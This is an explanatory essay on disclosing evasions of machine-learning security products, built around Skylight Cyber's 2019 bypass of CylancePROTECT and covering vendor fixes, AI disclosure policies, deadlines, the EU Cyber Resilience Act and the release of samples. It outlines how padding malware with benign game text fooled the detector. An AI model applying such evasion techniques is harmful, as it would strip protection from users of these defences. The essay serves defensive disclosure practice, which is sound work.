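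### The Cylance bypass of 2019

On 18 July 2019, the Sydney security company Skylight Cyber published a method for evading CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that relied heavily on machine learning. BlackBerry had bought its maker, Cylance, for $1.4 billion earlier that year.

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reports that the product's model gave too much weight to text from a particular video game. When the researchers added some of this text to malicious files, without changing the malicious code, the model usually rated the files benign. The method, which they called a "universal bypass", worked on the ten most common malware programs of May 2019 and, when they added the text several times, on 88.5% of a larger set of 384 malicious files. They also ran altered files on virtual machines with the product installed, and no other part of it blocked them.

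Skylight's chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, went to a journalist before contacting Cylance, according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019). He told Integris, an IT support company, that Skylight would have reported a software vulnerability but considered this "a passive bypass". The researchers withheld the name of the game and the text they had used to protect customers.

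Other people in the industry disliked this. Loeb (2019) noted in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* that researchers usually inform the vendor first, partly to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, such as a bet against the vendor's shares. Integris thought publishing first put users at risk. Holding back the text reduced that risk but did not remove it, because other researchers and criminals could learn from the article where to look.

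In its first statement, Cylance confirmed that an attacker could bypass "the anti-malware component" and promised an automatic fix within days. On 21 July, three days after publication, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) announced that it had repaired the scoring on its servers and would soon update the software on customers' computers. For the repair, the company added checks to the code that extracts features from a file to detect tampering, changed the model to detect when certain features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

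The company, CERT/CC and the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, all called the flaw a vulnerability. CERT/CC published a note about it on 1 August, and CISA repeated the warning the next day in *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019). The people who found the flaw did not call it a vulnerability, and because of that the company heard about it from the press. But CERT/CC's note lists no CVE number for the flaw and leaves the severity rating blank. AVID, a specialised catalogue of AI flaws, later gave it an AVID number and listed it as an adversarial example.

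### How much harm the bypass could have done

Cylance denied that the bypass was universal. It said the method could get past one component "in certain circumstances", and pointed out that the product also had memory defence, script control and device control.

CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the bypass's success rate as about 85% according to the researchers and 50% in Cylance's internal tests, without explaining the difference. CERT/CC concluded that an attacker would need little effort either way. If the bypass works on half of malicious programs, and the outcomes are independent, an attacker with five programs has about a 97% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.5^5).

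The objection about other components is harder to settle. Skylight's runs on virtual machines are better evidence than most component-level tests, because the rest of the product had a chance to react. But Skylight reports only that the altered files ran successfully, not how many it ran, which settings it used, or whether the malware then did any damage. Integris says Cylance advised customers to set memory protection and script control to block threats, which suggests that some had not done so. The components Cylance pointed to would have done little to protect those customers.

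BlackBerry Cylance had made a similar objection in *Responsible Disclosure Working for the Greater Good* (2017). It complained that a series of articles by another security company had shown that a tool could run and make a network connection on a protected machine, but not how an attacker would have gained access to the machine. This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims to have demonstrated a complete attack, but a weak defence of a product whose job is to stop malicious programs that have already reached the computer.

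Neither CERT/CC nor Cylance reported any criminal use of the 2019 method. There was strong evidence that the model was vulnerable, suggestive evidence that the whole product was, and no evidence that anyone had lost anything.

Cylance told CERT/CC that it had fully fixed the vulnerability. CERT/CC expected the fix to stop the original text and make similar methods harder to find, but it thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". Both could be right if Cylance meant only the method Skylight had published.

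Cylance then asked the testing company SE Labs to try the updated product. SE Labs altered common malware using the researchers' technique and others, and the product detected every variation, according to BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019). This is evidence that the repair covered more than the original samples. However, in that account Cylance does not give the number of samples or false alarms, or say whether SE Labs searched the repaired model for new weaknesses, as a determined attacker would.

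On 7 September, 51 days after its first article, Skylight published the name of the game and the text. It reported that the method still worked on the home edition and that Skylight could not check whether Cylance had fixed the business edition. If the method did still work on the home edition, publishing these details made home users easier targets, and they could do little about it.

### What AI vendors' disclosure policies cover

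A researcher who wants to report an evasion to the vendor first may find no way to do so. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025, revised January 2026) examined the public disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. It found no reporting channel for 96 of them (36%), not even an e-mail address for security problems. Only 48 (18%) explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

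They also report that adversarial examples were in scope in 80% of cases, but the policies mentioned adversarial examples only five times, and four of those mentions accepted them. One different decision would have changed the figure to 60% or 100%. Four is about 1.5% of all the vendors in the study.

The study also covers few companies whose main business is security. Piao and colleagues took their vendors from nine product categories, such as AI model providers, coding assistants and data science platforms, and none was for security products. Some large companies in the sample, including Microsoft and Google, also sell security products, but the figures can't show how antivirus vendors in general treat evasions. A vendor may also accept a report about a problem its policy doesn't mention. The coding-tool company Cursor, for example, had fixed AI vulnerabilities although its policy did not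 mention them.

The policies are more useful as a guide to describing a finding. Vendors most readily accepted flaws defined by their consequences, such as access to another customer's data, and placed 29 of 32 mentions in scope. They accepted jailbreaking, which means prompting a model to break its safety rules, in only three of 11 mentions. Eight vendors cited insufficient demonstrable impact as a reason for excluding AI issues, and five cited a lack of reproducibility. Vendors are therefore probably more willing to accept a report that malware ran on a protected computer than one that a model gave an incorrect score, provided the researcher has evidence that the malware ran.

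Vendors and researchers can also disagree about whether a finding is still valid. In July 2022, after the security company modzero reported a problem with CrowdStrike's endpoint software, CrowdStrike replied that the issue did not appear valid on a current version. It also declined to give modzero a trial licence to check this. Researchers should therefore ask at the start how they will be able to retest the product.

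### Why a repair may not end the problem

When a vendor fixes a conventional vulnerability, it changes the faulty code, and the researcher can check whether the attack still works. But a vendor that receives adversarial samples can block all of them within hours, for instance by their fingerprints, without doing much to stop the method that produced them.

To find out what a repair has achieved, the researcher needs to measure three rates. In a hypothetical example, a method originally gets 90 of 100 malicious files past a detector. After the repair, the detector catches all 90. The researcher then applies the same alteration to 100 new malicious files, and 20 get past. When the researcher repeats the whole search against the repaired detector, 70 of the 100 get past with a different alteration. The vendor could truthfully announce that it blocks every reported sample, even though an attacker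 willing to repeat the search has lost fairly little.

In the Cylance case, CERT/CC warned that the method Skylight used to find the weakness would probably work on other products that use machine learning. Google's repair in Gmail went further than blocking samples by making the published model less reliable for predicting how the private one would behave.

Repairs can also make a detector less accurate. Ashkenazy told Vice that the bias Skylight exploited existed because the product had been raising false alarms about games. He doubted that Cylance could retrain the model without losing accuracy or bringing the false alarms back. Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, expected retraining to be quick once he had the details. The company announced a repair within three days, but it did not publish false-alarm rates from before and after, so outsiders cannot tell whether the repair made the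 product less accurate.

*Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) describes a competition to make an image-recognition model harder to fool. The winning entry used more than a billion additional training images, but its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 79% to 62%, and the same kinds of alteration still fooled it more than half the time. Making a model resist one type of attack can also make it more vulnerable to another, so it may sometimes be best not to install a fix.

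Several vendors may share the weakness. If a researcher tells only one vendor and publishes after that vendor fixes it, the other vendors' customers learn about the problem at the same time as criminals. Telling every affected vendor takes longer, makes a leak more likely, and may not produce many repairs. Piao and colleagues cite an earlier case in which researchers found that a single, invisible change to a text could mislead commercial language products from several companies. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies did not repair their products at the time.

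Products that use the same type of model do not necessarily share a weakness, because few of Song and colleagues' attacks carried over between research models and commercial antivirus engines. A researcher should test at least a few other products before alarming their vendors, or ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to contact them.

### Telling users as well as vendors

Lohn and Hoffman, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), conclude that disclosure should depend less on vendors. Existing practice assumes that a patch will follow a report. If the vendor may never be able to patch a flaw completely, it makes little sense to keep the flaw secret until it is fixed, because users need to know what risk they are accepting and what else they can do about it.

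CERT/CC told Cylance customers to apply the patch and use other defences as well, because it was unclear whether the patch would stop similar methods. For example, a company could have an e-mail server or network monitor check files before they reached the protected computer. Companies can follow this advice without knowing the details of the attack, so the researcher or a coordinator can publish it early.

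Lohn and Hoffman also recommend that researchers provide more working attack code. They reason that many machine-learning systems adapt to their users, so a security team may have to attack its own copy to find out whether it is vulnerable. They consider sharing this code less risky than sharing attack code for ordinary software because attacks on machine learning tend to be unreliable outside the laboratory.

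That is a poor description of the Cylance bypass, though it may be true of one of their other examples, a pattern painted on a vehicle to fool a camera. The bypass worked on half of all malicious files by the lower of the two estimates, and CERT/CC judged that unsophisticated attackers could use it without rewriting their malware. Most antivirus customers also run the same model, so the result of one customer's test could apply to many others. The argument for giving out attack code is stronger for a network monitor that learns the normal traffic of one company.

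CERT/CC staff returned to the subject in *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems* (2024), by Householder, Sarvepalli and colleagues. Piao and colleagues cite it for the observation that AI vulnerabilities often depend on probabilities and fall outside the usual attack models, which makes them harder to classify, report and repair. They also describe a competing view, in which the mechanism of the failure matters less than the result. On that view, a flaw that leaks customers' data needs a repair whatever caused it, and existing policies already cover it. For security detectors, this competing view is more practical for deciding whether to accept a report, but the mechanism becomes important once the vendor has to repair the detector and show that the repair works.

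### What a useful report contains

The vendor has to be able to reproduce the evasion, judge how serious it is and test a repair. In addition to the test conditions that any study should state, such as the product's version and its connection to the cloud, a report to the vendor should include:

- the strongest claim the researcher has evidence for, such as "altered ransomware encrypted files on a connected machine", and the claims they have not tested
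- the original and altered samples in matching pairs, with fingerprints and the evidence that each altered sample still works
- the number of malicious files the researcher tried, the number the product detected before the alteration, and the number that then got past
- the result on files that played no part in developing the method
- the access the attacker needs, including the number of queries, any cost, and the working time it took to develop the method
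- the results of the same alteration on harmless files, which help the vendor foresee false alarms
- any sign that criminals already use the method, and the names of other products that may share the weakness
- the date on which the researcher intends to publish, and how they would like to retest the repair

The researcher may want to withhold some altered samples. If the vendor receives 80 of 100 and later blocks all 80, the other 20 can show whether the fix works on files the vendor has not seen. The researcher should tell the vendor that these files exist, so that the vendor does not mistake the test for a trap, and hand them over afterwards.

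In return, the vendor can report the three rates described above and the change in false alarms, or let someone independent measure them. It should also state which parts and editions of the product it has updated. Customers would not have had to rely on Skylight for that information if a public statement had listed CylancePROTECT and the home edition separately.

### Choosing a deadline

A deadline gives the vendor time to protect its customers and a reason to act promptly. In the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, promised response times ranged from fixed periods such as 90 days to "as soon as possible". The speed of a repair also varies between parts of one product. Cylance updated its servers three days after the disclosure and planned to update customers' computers within days, but according to Skylight the home edition was still vulnerable in September. It therefore makes sense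 to agree on separate dates for the cloud layer, the installed software and any deeper change to the model.

Whether a deadline reduces harm depends on how the vendor responds, as an invented example shows. Suppose criminals who already know a method harm two users a day, and publishing it in full before there is a fix raises that to 50 a day. With a 90-day deadline, a cooperative vendor fixes the problem in 30 days, and criminals harm 60 users. An uncooperative vendor does nothing until publication and then takes 30 days, so they harm 2 × 90 + 50 × 30 = 1,680 users. Without a deadline, every vendor takes 300 days, and they harm 600 users.

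If p is the share of vendors that cooperate, a deadline produces fewer victims on average when

60p + 1,680(1 − p) < 600,

which is true if p is more than two thirds. But the researcher doesn't have to publish everything when the deadline passes. If a summary without the crucial details raised the harm to only 10 users a day, an uncooperative vendor's customers would suffer 2 × 90 + 10 × 30 = 480 cases. The deadline would then be better than no deadline even if no vendor cooperated.

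In practice, researchers don't know these numbers, and the daily harm to users is especially hard to estimate. Still, the example supports setting a firm date for a public warning and a more flexible one for publishing the details. Evidence that criminals already use the method is a reason to issue the warning earlier, because secrecy then mostly protects the criminals.

Advances in AI are another reason for shorter periods. According to an article in Lawfare, AI systems help researchers find flaws and write attack code faster, which leaves defenders less time to check and repair the flaws. Researchers also lose time, according to the same article, when fear of legal action leads them to consult a lawyer before reporting. A vendor that wants early reports should therefore promise in its policy not to sue people who follow it. In Piao and colleagues' study, 67% of the policies that mentioned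 AI contained some form of this promise, compared with 18% of the others.

### When the Cyber Resilience Act applies

In the European Union, vendors also have legal deadlines. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. The Act covers antivirus software and intrusion detection systems, including products that were on sale before the reporting duty began.

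A repeatable method that criminals use to get malware past a particular product seems to meet the Act's definitions of both a vulnerability and active exploitation, which would bring it under this duty. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. Active exploitation requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the vulnerability in a system without its owner's permission. A single missed file is a much weaker candidate, since including it would require antivirus vendors to file reports constantly.

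The right response is less clear when a vendor finds several pieces of malware on customers' computers that all contain the same kind of harmless text. It could treat them as new malware that its model happened to miss and add them to its database, or it could conclude that criminals have found a weakness in the model, which would start the 24-hour period. The vendor has an incentive to prefer the first explanation. A sensible internal rule would be to test the same alteration on other malware as soon as analysts notice the pattern, and to treat it as a vulnerability if it works there too.

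A researcher's demonstration on their own computer does not count as active exploitation, because the owner has given permission. So if the Act had applied in July 2019, Skylight's article alone would not have obliged Cylance to report anything. The Act also does not require outside researchers to report what they find. For most adversarial samples from research, the researcher and the vendor will still agree on the timing between themselves.

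### Naming products and releasing samples

Users can't act on a warning if they don't know whether it concerns their product. Song and colleagues identified the product that failed their offline ransomware test only as AV2, so its customers couldn't know that their protection depended on an internet connection. Anonymous results also give a vendor little reason to improve and make it hard for other researchers to check the claim or find out later whether the vendor has fixed the product.

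Naming one product can mislead people about its competitors. Skylight chose Cylance because it was easy to obtain and well known, and did not test competing products. A customer who switched to another product after reading the article might have chosen one with the same weakness or a worse one. Criminals can also learn from the name which product a method works against.

The first problem is fairly simple to solve if researchers state which products they tested and which they did not. The second mostly goes away once the vendor fixes the flaw. Researchers should normally name the product once the vendor has updated it or the deadline has passed, and earlier if criminals are already using the method and users can protect themselves.

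Releasing the samples and the code needs more caution. Other researchers can use them to reproduce the result, and security teams can use them to check their own systems. But each sample is working malware that detectors have failed to recognise, and code that makes more of them may remain useful to criminals after the vendor has blocked the originals. The danger depends on how easily someone can apply the method to other malware. A program that needs weeks of adjustment for each file is much less useful to a criminal than a piece of text that works on half of all files.

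In September 2019, Skylight asked readers with the business edition to confirm that Cylance had repaired it. Wanting confirmation was reasonable, and readers could check using the text Skylight published. But a few trusted customers or a testing laboratory could have checked privately, without Skylight giving everyone the text while home users were, by its own account, still exposed.

A researcher can publish the general method, the counts, the fingerprints of the samples and the results of the repair, and share the working samples only with vendors and with researchers who can show that they will handle them safely. If the alteration does not depend on the malicious code, the researcher can also release harmless programs altered in the same way, so that others can study how a detector responds. The researcher can publish the code that makes the samples once independent tests show that the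 main affected products resist new samples made with it as well as the old ones. If no such repair is possible, the researcher should withhold the parts that make the attack easy to use, even though this makes the work harder to reproduce.
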